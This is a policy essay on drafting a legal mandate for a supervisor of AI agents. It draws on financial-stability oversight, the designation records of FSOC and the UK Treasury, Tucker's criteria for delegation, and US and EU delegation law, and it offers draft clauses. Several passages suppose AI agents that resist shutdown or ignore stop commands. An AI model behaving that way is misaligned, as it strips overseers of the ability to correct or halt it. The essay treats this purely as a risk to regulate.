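A country whose agents depend on foreign models could lose access to those models if another government restricted exports. That risk is a real reason to have a backup, but it is a mistake to stretch it into a case for a national champion. A second foreign supplier, or an open-weight model that users have already downloaded, might work as well, and a domestic model could depend on the same foreign chips and cloud services.

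British ministers already want the Financial Policy Committee to consider the stability risks of AI and to support a financial strategy that includes the safe adoption of AI. An agent supervisor could expect similar instructions, perhaps with a request to find out what holds back the country's own AI companies. Suppose three foreign companies supply 40, 30 and 30% of the models. If the supervisor then persuaded everyone to switch to one national supplier, the concentration index would rise from 3,400 to 10,000, and a single fault could stop every agent in the country.

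## How a loosely worded mandate leads to inaction

A supervisor can use the vagueness of "stability" to do very little, as well as to stretch the word to cover home ownership. The same agency can do both, because it can easily publish another study or give another speech, while a binding order to a large company is likely to meet resistance. Inaction bias is an agency's tendency to wait because the drawbacks of acting are visible now and the benefits are uncertain and come later.

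### A good rule that looks like a bad one

Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, an average loss of $1 billion a year. A rule that halves the chance would save an average of $0.5 billion a year and cost companies $0.4 billion a year, so it is worth having.

Companies would see the rule's $0.4 billion annual cost in their accounts, but nobody would see its benefit, a disaster that doesn't happen. An official who rejects the rule has a 90% chance of finishing a five-year term without a disaster. Adopting it raises that chance to 95%, but costs companies $2 billion over the term and draws many complaints. If a disaster happens anyway, critics will say the rule failed.

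Even a century without a disaster would be weak evidence that the rule had worked, because the chance of such a century is 37% with the rule and 13% without it.

An undefined mandate makes waiting even safer for the agency, because nobody can show that it failed. If its duty is to protect "stability", every quiet year looks like a success, whether the agency reduced the danger or was lucky. After a Council meeting in September 2026, the US Treasury reported that the financial system "remains resilient" (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*). Outsiders have no agreed standard for checking that claim, though it may well be true. A tolerance for each critical function would at least let people ask whether the last drill had met it.

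### Four American designations, then none

The Financial Stability Oversight Council finished its designation rule in April 2012 and took more than a year to designate its first companies. The Congressional Research Service gives the full list:

| Company | Designated | Released | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 9 July 2013 | 29 September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | 9 July 2013 | 29 June 2016 | Council vote, after the company shrank |
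| Prudential | 20 September 2013 | 17 October 2018 | Council vote, although its total assets had grown |
| MetLife | 19 December 2014 | 30 March 2016 | Court ruling |

Designation was supposed to bring stricter requirements from the Federal Reserve. The Fed proposed some but struggled to adapt bank rules to other businesses. It never finished the requirements, so none of the four companies ever had to meet them.

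There is no public record of the Council starting to designate any company since 2014. Its designations committee was required to meet every quarter, but the inspectors general who audit the Council's member agencies found that it did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, missing about 18 meetings in a row (Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026)). The Council explained that nobody had selected a company for the committee to consider. Two other committees were meeting regularly to look for threats, and the auditors found no fault with the Council's efforts. They suggested changing the charter so that the designations committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review.

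The guidance proposed in March 2026 would again put market-wide rules ahead of designation. "The bar for designation is set very high," a Treasury official said, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. Three campaign groups objected in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* that the change would make it harder to designate risky firms. There is some evidence for their view. The Council first adopted this approach in 2019, but by November 2025 regulators had introduced almost no market-wide rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. As of early December 2026, no company is known to have been designated beyond the original four.

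### Three years to the first British designation

In June 2023, Parliament gave the Treasury power to designate critical third parties. The regulators published their final rules in November 2024, and these took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designated none that year, even after the Amazon outage in October disrupted British banks.

In a report on AI in finance, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The committee said it was unclear why the Treasury had been "so slow to use the new powers at its disposal". It also accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden rejected that description on 1 April 2026, pointing to the Bank's scenario analysis, its surveys of firms and its simulations of trading agents. She said only that preparations for designation were advancing and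 that Treasury officials were gathering evidence.

*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained of "apparent inertia" at the Treasury and of powers "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". The Treasury minister Lucy Rigby replied that the government expected to make its first decisions in 2026, but she would not name the companies under consideration.

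The Treasury kept to that timetable. It announced its first designations on 10 July, in the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, and a second group in November. Hillier's criticism was fair in April but partly out of date by the summer. The designations cover the big cloud companies the Committee had asked for, but still no specialist AI developer. Wraight reports that the government expects the number of designated companies to remain small.

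EU regulators named their providers only ten months after the EU's rules began to apply (Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025)). But the EU had adopted its law in December 2022, so it and Britain both took about three years from the statute to the first designation. Vague wording doesn't explain the British delay very well, since the test for designation is fairly specific, but the Treasury had no deadline for its decision.

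### What stability committees did with a new tool

Two cases are too few to show whether an agency's design affects how often it acts, but *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (2020), by the economists Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang, examines the question across 58 countries, using the countercyclical buffer. Edge and Liang count 47 countries with a multi-agency financial stability committee, up from 12 before the crisis. They class only 13 of the committees as strong, meaning broadly that the committee has a basis in law, a chair, a voting procedure and some means of getting action. By May 2019, 14 countries had used the buffer. Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use it as those with the weakest, and they responded more to fast credit growth.

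Countries whose committees had four or more member agencies were also less likely to use the buffer than countries with a single responsible authority. An agent supervisor built out of the existing regulators for health, energy, finance and telecoms would risk the same inaction.

Edge and Liang found no such effect on the extra capital that systemically important banks must hold. The Basel Committee sets detailed rules for this surcharge and a country decides on it once, whereas it must reassess the buffer regularly. A committee's strength seems to matter most where somebody has to take the initiative, which an agent supervisor would have to do constantly.

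The study is limited as evidence about mandates because it compares the committees' powers and procedures, not the wording of their purposes. Edge and Liang also don't judge whether the countries that used the buffer were right to do so. Fear after the last crisis might have led some countries both to build a strong committee and to raise the buffer, but the difference remained after Edge and Liang adjusted for the severity of each country's bank losses.

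They think so many committees are weak because most governments created theirs largely to show voters that they were correcting past mistakes. An earlier paper by Edge and Liang (2017), *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks*, found that of 41 committees, only two could direct countercyclical action and 11 could tell another agency to comply or explain. After an AI disaster, a legislature could easily make the same choice and set up an agent supervisor with little power to act.

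### Other reasons for doing nothing

Restraint may be correct. In the example of the $50 billion disaster, the rule pays for itself only if the yearly chance of disaster is at least 1.6%. A supervisor who puts it at 1.5% should reject the rule, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI agents that precisely. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and sits on the US Council, called predicting the systemic effects of a company's distress "an extremely difficult task" and doubted that bank rules would work for other businesses. The Fed's failure to finish its requirements lends his doubts some support. In 2019, Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, welcomed the fact that no companies were still designated, on the grounds that designation had encouraged them to reduce their risks, though this fits GE Capital much better than Prudential.

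A lack of powers explains part of the American record. The Council is not a regulator and, apart from designating, can mostly only recommend. It has only once used its formal power to recommend new rules to a regulator, for money market funds in 2012. Even then, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had reportedly asked for the recommendation because most of the other commissioners would not vote for reform. In Britain, the regulators had their rules ready but could not apply them to anyone until the Treasury acted.

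Litigation probably also deters the Council from designating companies, but the MetLife ruling can't fully explain the inaction, because the Council seems to have stopped starting designations more than a year before the judge ruled. Dodd-Frank also makes it riskier to designate a company by mistake than to mistakenly leave one out, because a designated company has 30 days to sue, while the public has no matching right to challenge a failure to designate.

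Vague wording can't fully explain the inaction either. In 2012 the same Council designated eight payment and clearing systems because of their importance to financial stability, a term just as undefined there, and all eight are still designated. The Congressional Research Service thinks this caused little controversy because the requirements resembled existing regulation. The systems also gained access to the Fed's lending and payment services. Four companies were singled out for unfamiliar rules and got no such benefit, so they had strong reasons to resist. A clearer mandate would not have removed their objections, but it would have made it harder for the Council to stop without explaining why.

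### Duties to act or explain

Dodd-Frank already contains a weak duty of this kind. Every year, each voting member of the Council must either state that the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to ensure stability, or list what else they should do. A member can sign the general statement without considering any particular danger.

The duty would be stronger if it applied to a specific finding. Under the guidance proposed in March, the Financial Stability Oversight Council could notify a regulator in writing of a risk and ask it to reply within a set period with the action it proposes. This procedure is sensible, but the Council could only request a reply, and a later Council could drop the procedure as easily as previous ones dropped earlier guidance. A legislature could put the procedure in the statute.

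An agent supervisor's explanation should include an estimate of the risk and the evidence that would change the decision. An official who rejected the $0.4 billion rule would have to write that the yearly chance of disaster was probably below 1.6%, and why. Others could then dispute the figure. Without such a requirement, the supervisor could every year reissue the same paragraph about monitoring developments. Some explanations would reveal weaknesses to attackers, so the supervisor should be able to give those explanations to a legislative committee in private first.

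### Deadlines for decisions

Most of the deadlines in the American law protect companies. Once the Council proposes a designation, the company gets a hearing and the Council has a limited time to decide. The Council must also reconsider every designation at least once a year, but it never has to reconsider a company it left out. An agent statute could require a yearly decision on the largest undesignated providers as well.

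The deadline should be for deciding whether to designate a company, and the decision may be no. The Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate certain kinds of company by a set date, which could force a designation the evidence doesn't support. If the 2023 Act had instead required the first decisions within a year of the rules taking effect, they would have been due in January 2026, six months before the Treasury announced them. A hurried decision is easier to overturn in court, so the supervisor should be able to extend the deadline once if it publishes its reasons.

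Missing the deadline must also have a consequence. The American designations committee missed its meetings for more than four years, and the main result was a suggestion to relax the requirement.

### Presumptions triggered by an indicator

A presumption takes effect automatically unless the supervisor decides otherwise. Dodd-Frank applies one to large banks that took government capital during the financial crisis. If such a bank gives up its holding-company status to escape stricter rules, the law treats it as a designated company anyway. The bank can appeal, but it needs a two-thirds vote of the Council, including the chair, to succeed. Zions, the only bank to have used this route, won its appeal in 2018.

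The Council needs the same two-thirds vote to release a bank like Zions as it does to designate any other company. With ten voting members, that means seven votes, so four members, or the chair alone, can prevent a designation. Under the presumption, four members can also prevent a release. If the Council does not reach a decision, an ordinary company stays unsupervised, while a bank in Zions' position stays supervised.

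For agents, the trigger might be one model running more than 40% of the agents in a critical function (an illustrative figure). Most alarms from such an indicator would be false, so it should trigger only light measures, such as reporting duties and a drill, and never a shutdown. Companies might also stay at 39% to avoid the trigger, so the supervisor must remain free to act below the threshold.

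An indicator that officials may ignore will probably have little effect on their decisions. In the published version of *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), Edge and Liang found that credit growth made countries more likely to raise the buffer, while the credit-to-GDP gap, the official guide, had no significant effect. Given the gap's mixed record, those countries may have been right to distrust it. A presumption should therefore only create a duty to act, and a reassuring indicator should never excuse the supervisor from that duty.

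A clause combining all of this could read, "When a published indicator passes its threshold, the supervisor shall within 90 days either use its powers or publish its reasons for not using them. If it does neither, the providers concerned shall report and test as if designated, until the supervisor decides otherwise. The supervisor may act before any threshold is passed."

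## What the legislature should settle itself

A duty to act or explain only helps if the supervisor knows what it has to achieve. Legislators can't set every threshold for AI agents, and they would have to revise the numbers constantly if they tried. But restoring a hospital's access to its model before a payment firm's affects who bears a loss, and legislators shouldn't leave such choices to officials without meaning to.

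### Paul Tucker's conditions

In *Unelected Power* (2018), the former Bank of England deputy governor Paul Tucker worked out when a democracy may hand power to officials whom politicians can't easily dismiss or overrule. He doesn't think expertise is reason enough. Experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians, as he argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. Officials need independence where politicians can't credibly commit to a policy that most people want. For example, a minister who wants low inflation may still be tempted to cut interest rates before an election.

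Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Tucker's seven criteria. A legislature should delegate a task to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

- it can specify the goal;
- society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
- politicians would have trouble committing to the policy;
- people are confident that the agency's tools will work, and there are outside experts in the field;
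- the agency won't have to make big choices about who gains and loses, about society's values or about political power;
- the legislature is able to oversee the agency;
- society can give officials enough esteem to make them want to keep to the goal.

The commitment works because officials who care about their reputation will stick to a goal when others can see whether they meet it. A vague goal removes that pressure. In an article for the Cato Institute, Tucker wrote that "committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all".

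Tucker adds that the legislature should rank the agency's objectives if it has several, and that legislators have to understand what they are enacting. One of his examples of a bad delegation is the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which Congress created in 2008. According to *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of the book, Congress charged the agency with extending home ownership, minimising risk and protecting financial stability. Those goals conflict, and choosing between them greatly affects who gains.

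A goal can be specific and still be hard to monitor. Tucker suggests that a legislature could set a maximum expected frequency for severe financial crises. For AI agents, nobody could check such a limit soon enough, because a few years without a crisis would be little evidence that the limit was being met. An impact tolerance is easier to monitor because a drill can test it within a year.

### Which tasks suit officials

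Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, reach a partly similar answer from a mathematical model. In the model, a policy's result depends on the policymaker's talent, effort and luck, which nobody can observe separately. An official wants outsiders to think highly of their talent, perhaps to get a better job later, while a politician only needs a result good enough to win re-election.

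If T is the variance of talent among possible policymakers and N is the variance of luck, the reward for a little more effort is:

official: T / (T + N)

politician: 1 / √(2π(T + N))

The formulas set the value of a reputation and the value of office both at 1. The higher the reward, the harder the policymaker works. Some illustrative values show what matters:

| Task | T | N | Official | Politician |
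|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with results that depend partly on luck | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Hard, with the same amount of luck | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Hard, with results that depend mostly on luck | 4 | 196 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Officials do better at hard tasks because good results are then stronger evidence of their talent. Supervising AI agents is surely a hard task. But disasters are rare, so a supervisor's record over a few years will depend mostly on luck. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor monitoring doesn't favour either kind of policymaker, since it makes both work less. In their formulas, though, the official's reward falls faster than the politician's as luck matters more, and eventually drops below it. This is another reason to judge a supervisor by drills and tolerances rather than by the absence of disasters, which depends more on luck.

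The model also covers tasks that involve dividing something among voters. With three voters, a politician can win by giving half to each of two and nothing to the third. Voters who don't yet know whether they will be left out would prefer an official told to divide equally. If nobody can give the official clear instructions, cautious voters prefer the politician, who at least has to please a majority.

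A legislature could give clear instructions for the baby milk shortage, in which 6,000 shops got 200 cases each and 4,000 got none. A cap of 120 cases per shop would give every shop the same amount, moving 480,000 cases from the early buyers to the late ones. A supervisor could reasonably impose that cap if the statute told it to share scarce essentials equally. Without such an instruction, the supervisor would have to decide for itself which shops should get the milk.

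*Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008), a follow-up on policymakers with several tasks, favours politicians when society's preferences are uncertain or when losers need compensation. It favours officials when short-term thinking is a problem or when vested interests have a lot at stake. With AI agents, developers have enormous stakes, which favours officials, but the public hasn't settled how much disruption or automation it will accept, which favours politicians. The sensible response is for politicians to choose the goal and officials to work out how to reach it. Britain already does this with inflation, where ministers choose the target and the Bank of England sets interest rates.

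### What the critics say

Van 't Klooster (2019), in a review of *Unelected Power*, counts between 17 and more than 40 conditions in Tucker's principles, depending on how one groups them. Tucker presents them all as necessary. Van 't Klooster finds this implausible, since an agency wouldn't become illegitimate just because it could impose a ruinous fine. He thinks the conditions work better as a description of an agency that would be safe from the usual objections. That reading seems right, and it makes the conditions more useful here, since no supervisor of AI agents could meet all of them at the start.

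Dietsch's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that central banks can't avoid choosing who gains and loses. The Bank of England estimated that its bond buying raised the wealth of the poorest tenth of households by about £3,000 and that of the wealthiest by an average of £350,000. In *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019), Dietsch argues that strictly applying Tucker's ban on such choices would end central bank independence, which he considers as undesirable as leaving the effects unchecked. The ban is narrower than this suggests, because Tucker mainly wants the legislature to make the big choices in advance. But a supervisor of AI agents would face many choices that no legislature foresaw.

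Alesina and Tabellini assume that officials further their careers by doing their jobs well, which is the weak point in their argument. The best-paying employer for an official who used to supervise AI agents may well be an AI company, and it might prefer someone who had been lenient. A waiting period before officials can join companies they supervised would help, though it would also make the supervisory job less attractive to people with the right skills.

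*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) compared US states and found that those with elected regulators had more pro-consumer policies, which is also evidence against a general preference for appointed officials. When politicians appoint the regulator, regulation becomes one issue among many at an election, and most voters choose candidates based on other issues. Electing regulators might work less well for AI agents, because voters notice high prices but not a disaster that a regulator prevented. Still, the finding is a good reason for the legislature to stay involved after it delegates the work.

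### How vague the law allows a mandate to be

#### The United States

American courts let Congress delegate power to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of a fund that subsidises phone and internet access asked the Supreme Court to adopt a stricter test, and the Court refused by six votes to three. Congress must make clear the general policy an agency has to pursue and the boundaries of its authority. How much guidance it must give depends on how much power it hands over.

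The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. A later article from the Cato Institute argues that precedent would allow the Court to do so again. Even so, a duty to protect "the stability of the AI agent ecosystem" would probably survive, at least if the statute also defined the ecosystem and limited the supervisor's powers.

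Even if the mandate survives that test, the supervisor might not be able to do much with it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that a general phrase in the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push electricity generation away from coal. A supervisor that relied on the word "stability" to halt every agent built on a popular model would face the same objection. Congress should therefore write into the statute both the power to stop groups of agents and the conditions for using it.

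Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. For the previous forty years, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* notes that Justice Elena Kagan cited the ruling while reading the FCC's powers narrowly. If Congress wrote only that disruption must be "severe", judges would ultimately decide what that meant. If it wrote "severe, as the supervisor defines by rule within the following limits", the supervisor would have more discretion, and judges would mostly check whether it had kept to the limits and reasoned properly.

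American legislators have also lost much of their ability to shield an agency from the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the limits that protected regulators' independence (Totenberg 2026, *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*). Critics fear that the ruling could be used against energy and nuclear regulators (Clark, Cheuk and Farah 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). Congress could therefore hardly give an agent supervisor the job security that Tucker recommends. In slides on his book *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2023) argues that a specific objective limits how far politicians can change policy by choosing who runs an agency. That makes a precise mandate more valuable in the United States than in places where officials have secure terms.

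#### The European Union

EU law is stricter about delegating to agencies. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice considered powers that the European Coal and Steel Community had given to private bodies managing a scrap-metal scheme. The court allowed delegating clearly defined executive powers that others could review against objective criteria, but not discretion wide enough to make economic policy.

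The short-selling judgment of January 2014 shows how legislators can satisfy this rule. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The EU had let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban the practice in emergencies, and Britain challenged the power. The court upheld the power because the legislators had set close limits on it. The authority could act only against a threat to orderly markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national regulators had not done enough. It also had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, weigh specified factors and review each measure at least every three months.

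An EU agent supervisor could probably issue warnings under a general duty to protect stability. A power to order agents to stop would need conditions like those on the power to restrict short selling. The statute could, for example, require a threat to critical functions in two or more countries and an inadequate national response, and make each order expire unless the supervisor renewed it. To allow officials wider discretion, legislators would have to give the power to the European Commission or national governments. Even then, the EU treaties require the legislature to decide the essential elements of a policy area itself.

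*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* discusses a related concern that the legal scholar Palumbo raises about the EU's existing digital laws. Palumbo argues that "systemic risk" is so vague in these laws that it is unclear how much political discretion legislators have delegated, and to whom. Palumbo thinks financial supervisors have a firmer democratic basis because their mandates and indicators are more explicit.

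Britain has no equivalent limit, since courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much. Parliament would have to restrain itself.

### Applying the conditions to the four harms

Service outages come closest to meeting Tucker's criteria. Nobody wants longer interruptions, a drill can show whether a hospital stays within its tolerance, and politicians are tempted to put off paying for backups. It is harder to decide how much disruption is acceptable and who reconnects first. Ministers should propose the tolerances and the order of priority, and the legislature should approve them before an outage, when nobody knows which patients or companies will lose.

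Security cascades are similar, because few people would defend the spread of a compromise. The uncertainty is about the tools, since nobody has measured how fast compromises spread between real agents. That needn't rule out delegation. Money and Banking supports the Federal Reserve's independence on financial resilience, although it considers the Fed's tools for that work still in development. But the uncertainty is a reason to start with drills, contact records and short quarantines, whose effects are easy to reverse.

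A mandate covering economic shocks could be narrow or broad, depending on how the legislature defines the harm. Keeping essential goods available in a sudden shortage is a limited task, but protecting jobs or companies from AI would mean deciding who gains from a new technology, and Tucker would leave that kind of choice to elected politicians.

Loss of control is the hardest to classify. Most people presumably want to be able to stop a dangerous agent, so the goal is fairly settled. They disagree about how likely a disaster is and how much to give up to prevent it. The commitment problem is severe, because a government that fears falling behind its rivals will want to postpone any burdensome restriction. But stop drills are imperfect evidence, and nobody can be confident that the available tools would work against a very capable system. A supervisor could be responsible for testing and reporting,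 and for stopping particular agents under stated conditions. The legislature should keep the decision to halt a whole class of AI development. It should also keep responsibility for gradual disempowerment, since that concerns political power itself.

### Three ways to write the clause

The drafts below are illustrations, and the figures in square brackets are placeholders.

#### A general duty

"The supervisor shall protect and enhance the stability of the AI agent ecosystem."

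#### A closed list

"The supervisor shall act against the following harms and no others:

- (a) the interruption of a critical function because AI agents, or a service they share, stop working;
- (b) a shortage of essential goods because AI agents act alike or react to one another;
- (c) harmful actions that spread between AI agents with different owners;
- (d) death, injury or damage caused by an AI agent that its operator cannot stop."

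#### A ranked list with limits

"1. The supervisor shall:

- (a) protect people's ability to direct, correct and stop AI agents, alone or together, where losing it could kill [50] people or stop a critical function for [a week], even if no harm has occurred;
- (b) keep critical functions within the tolerances that [the legislature] has approved when AI agents, or services they share, stop working or do the wrong thing;
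- (c) limit harmful actions that spread between AI agents with different owners, where they could reach [5%] of the agents in a critical function;
- (d) protect the supply of essential goods against sudden disruption that arises because AI agents act alike or react to one another, where [a tenth] of shops could run out for more than [two days].

2. Where these duties conflict, the earlier one prevails, unless the supervisor estimates that following it would cost more lives than it saved.

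3. Job losses, falls in the value of companies, the content of lawful messages and the ordinary effects of competition are not in themselves harms under this section. Financial stability remains the responsibility of the financial authorities, which the supervisor shall assist at their request.

4. [The legislature] shall review this section every [five] years and the tolerances every year."

### Five cases

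The table compares the drafts with a fourth option, in which the legislature passes no general mandate and adds narrower duties to existing laws.

| Case | General duty | Closed list | Ranked list with limits | Narrower duties in existing laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provider is down for a day | Probably covered, with no standard for how long is too long | Covered if it interrupts a critical function, however briefly | Covered where a critical function exceeds its tolerance | Each sector's regulator covers its own firms; nobody sets priorities across sectors |
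| Agents drive a market fall | Arguably covered, so two authorities may give conflicting orders | Not covered | Financial authorities decide; the supervisor assists | Financial authorities decide, but may lack power over the agents' developers |
| A compromise spreads between agents | Probably covered | Covered, even if it reaches only two agents | Covered if it could reach enough agents in a critical function | Companies report under cyber law; somebody would need a new duty to combine the reports |
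| Agents resist shutdown but have done no damage | Unclear, since the ecosystem is still working | Not covered until there is damage | Covered if the possible harm is serious enough | Covered only if legislators amend the AI safety laws |
| Jobs disappear gradually | Unclear; officials could argue either way | Not covered | Not covered, unless people can no longer take over a critical function | Left to employment and welfare policy |

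#### Where the general duty fails

The general duty works least well on the questions legislators most need to decide. If agents resisted shutdown, one supervisor could call the resistance the gravest threat to stability, while another could point out that every service was running normally. Officials could disagree just as much about job losses. In the United States, judges might then decide which official had understood Congress correctly.

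Its advantage is that it would cover dangers nobody has thought of, which has some value in a field that changes so fast. But a legislature could get much of that benefit by requiring the supervisor to report new dangers and ask for wider authority.

#### Where the closed list fails

The closed list protects best against mission creep. Its wording on loss of control has the same flaw as the American state laws, which mostly apply only after damage occurs, but a drafter could easily correct this. Dangers that legislators don't foresee, as happened with cyber risk in British finance, are a harder problem. A legislature that prefers a closed list should therefore let ministers propose additions, with a vote before they take effect.

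The list also lacks any threshold, so a two-minute interruption at one clinic would count. The supervisor would have to ignore most of its statutory duty, and would then have nearly as much discretion as under the general duty.

#### What the ranked list would cost

The ranked list gives the clearest answers, but some of its numbers will be wrong. A threshold of 5% of agents could miss a compromise of the only three agents controlling a dam. Clause (a) may still catch that case because it covers events that "could" endanger more than 50 people. The thresholds should therefore determine only when the supervisor must act, and the supervisor should still be able to collect information about events below them.

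Putting control first is defensible because losing the ability to stop agents may be permanent, while an outage is temporary. But a strict ranking could force the supervisor to issue a harmful order. Suppose agents at a chemical plant ignore stop commands, with a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 50 people, an average of 0.5 deaths. Switching off their model would also disable a hospital's alerts and cause two deaths on average. Under a strict ranking, the supervisor would have to switch it off. The exception in paragraph 2 lets the supervisor cut off the plant's agents by other means and leave the model running. Such estimates will be rough, and the exception weakens the clear ranking that Tucker wants, but legislators would find it hard to defend a rule that required the shutdown.

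Four duties may also be too many for one agency. Tucker would allow several missions only if the missions are closely connected, each one meets the criteria, and combining them gives materially better results. Outages, spreading compromises and loss of control are connected because a supervisor needs the same records of models, owners and contacts for all three. The duty on essential goods fits least well, and a legislature could give it to a consumer or food agency without damaging the rest of the clause.

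Van 't Klooster points out that a mandate can't change too often if its purpose is to bind politicians. Companies might also delay expensive backups if they expected the legislature to drop the duty at the five-year review. Yet AI may change so much in five years that the original wording makes little sense. Reviewing the tolerances every year and the harms every five is a compromise, and the clause should stay in force if the legislature misses a review.

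### Doing without a general mandate

Legislators could amend existing laws instead of adding the new clause. Financial authorities could get access to information about models. Cyber law could cover harmful instructions that pass between agents without any unauthorized access. AI safety laws could require reports when a model evades control, even if nobody gets hurt. Health regulators could set tolerances for hospitals.

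This approach would keep each duty narrow enough to monitor and assign it to regulators who already know their sectors. It would leave less room for mission creep, and an American court would be less likely to object to a health regulator setting rules for hospitals than to a new body halting agents across the economy. It would also be quicker, because legislators could amend one law at a time.

Sector regulators could miss common exposures that cross sectors. A health regulator could see that a hospital depended on a model, and a financial regulator could see that a bank depended on the same model, without either learning that a single fault would stop both. In a long outage, each would press the provider to reconnect its own sector first. Financial stability committees with more member agencies used a new tool less often, which suggests that a promise to coordinate wouldn't be enough.

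A legislature could close part of this gap with a small central office that collects failure records from every sector, runs joint drills and publishes its findings, but can't give orders. Tucker's point about expertise supports this, since experts who only advise don't need insulation from politics. The office would suit a country where people still disagree about how much risk from AI agents to accept. It would not be enough to stop a security compromise that spreads within minutes, so the statute would have to name in advance which existing authority may order agents to stop, and under what conditions.
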